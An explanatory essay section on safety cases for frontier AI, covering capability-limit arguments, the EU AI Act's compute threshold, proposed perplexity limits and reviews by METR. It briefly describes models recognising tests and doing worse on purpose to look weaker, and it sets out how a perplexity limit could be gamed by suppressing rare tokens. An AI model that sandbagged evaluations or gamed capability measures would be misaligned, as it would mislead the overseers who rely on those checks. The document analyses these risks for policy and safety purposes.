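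### When the argument is that the model is too weak

Safety cases for frontier AI often use capability in the opposite way. Among other dangers, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Later claims concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

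A claim that a model is too weak to do harm is very different from a claim that a network is large enough to satisfy its safety specification.

| | Large enough to comply | Too weak to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| What the claim covers | At least one setting of the weights | Every way of using this model |
| One successful example | Proves the claim | Refutes the claim |
| A failed attempt in a test | Weak evidence against it | Weak evidence for it |
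| A move to a larger architecture that contains the old one | The claim still holds | The claim may fail |
| Better training, prompts or tools | The claim still holds | The claim may fail |

Developers can't establish through tests alone that a model is too weak to do something harmful, because they have to show that nobody can get the model to do it.

METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were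 not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

If a safety case relies mainly on limited capability, it needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and this is becoming difficult to establish. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find such a limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit from the results. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the tests, past trends and some information from Anthropic.

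Such judgements also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.6 in five months. A safety case based on the claim that "the model cannot do tasks longer than this" therefore needs an expiry date. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

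Anthropic's own report lists several of these weaknesses: the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. A model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose and so look weaker than it is.

### Limits on computing power

Regulators need a measure that they can apply before anyone has tested a model. The EU AI Act uses the total number of arithmetic operations in training. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its provider has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks. The provider may argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risks, and the European Commission may adjust the threshold.

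Training compute is commonly estimated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. The threshold is an indirect measure of what training is likely to have produced. A model a tenth of the size, trained on ten times as much text, would use the same compute, so the threshold doesn't measure parameter count, let alone the set of functions an architecture can compute.

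The link between compute and capability also weakens as training methods improve. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them. We can't tell from this whether the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ covers them all.

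A compute threshold is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, since developers know a model's training compute before training ends. But falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a model is harmless.

### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more direct measure. As Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported, Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on shared limits with perplexity as a common metric. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next tokens the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then

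log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + … + log pₙ)/n

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of about 1.39. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as pretraining loss, the error that developers minimise in the first stage of training.

A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies limit how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a company would have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

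Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve, even if compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who prefers it to compute alone for this reason. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

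A limit on perplexity does little to constrain the capability a model gains in later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit set at GPT-4o's perplexity would also have allowed o3.

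Kaplan makes the same objection in his reply to OpenAI. Pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. A limit on pretraining loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. He also considers the measure easy to game. He still published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks the industry must avoid AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight.

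*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of 0. The logarithm of 0 makes its perplexity infinite, so it would count as the weakest possible model by this measure.

A company could take a less obvious approach and lower the scores of a few rare tokens that make up 1% of the test text. If their typical probability drops from e⁻² to e⁻²⁰, the log-perplexity rises by 0.01 × 18 = 0.18, which hides more than a year of progress at the recent rate. The company can restore the scores after the test. An auditor with access to the model could catch this, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler versions. They also note that it may be unclear what counts as gaming if a company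 changes its training objective or how it divides text into tokens.

They also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit, or regulators relaxed it, capabilities could jump. They find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher better than any human. Even so, they support the proposal because it would provide more time and could serve as a basis for broader limits.

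Pachocki also acknowledges several problems, and Larsen and colleagues list four of them. The number is hard to compare across companies, it is not tied to tests that call for a particular action, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The first problem seems the easiest to solve, since a third party could test every company's models on the same text.

### Weak models can still break rules

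A model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still break ordinary safety rules. METR's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows why a safety case must assess these two risks separately. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks and, on an open-ended research task, made poor choices about what to measure. These weaknesses make it less likely that the model could run a long research project by itself, which supports the claim that it can't cause catastrophic harm. But a company that lets the model manage its files or send payments needs it to follow nuanced instructions, so for that use the same weaknesses are evidence against safety.

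A cap on capability could make this conflict worse. To refuse a disguised request for help with a weapon, a model has to recognise what the person is asking for, which may take much of the knowledge needed to answer. If the model can't answer, failing to refuse does little damage. But for rules that are easy to break by accident, such as "never delete a customer's records", a weaker model may well be more dangerous. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it is weak therefore needs separate evidence that it follows such rules, or a safeguard outside the model that enforces them.
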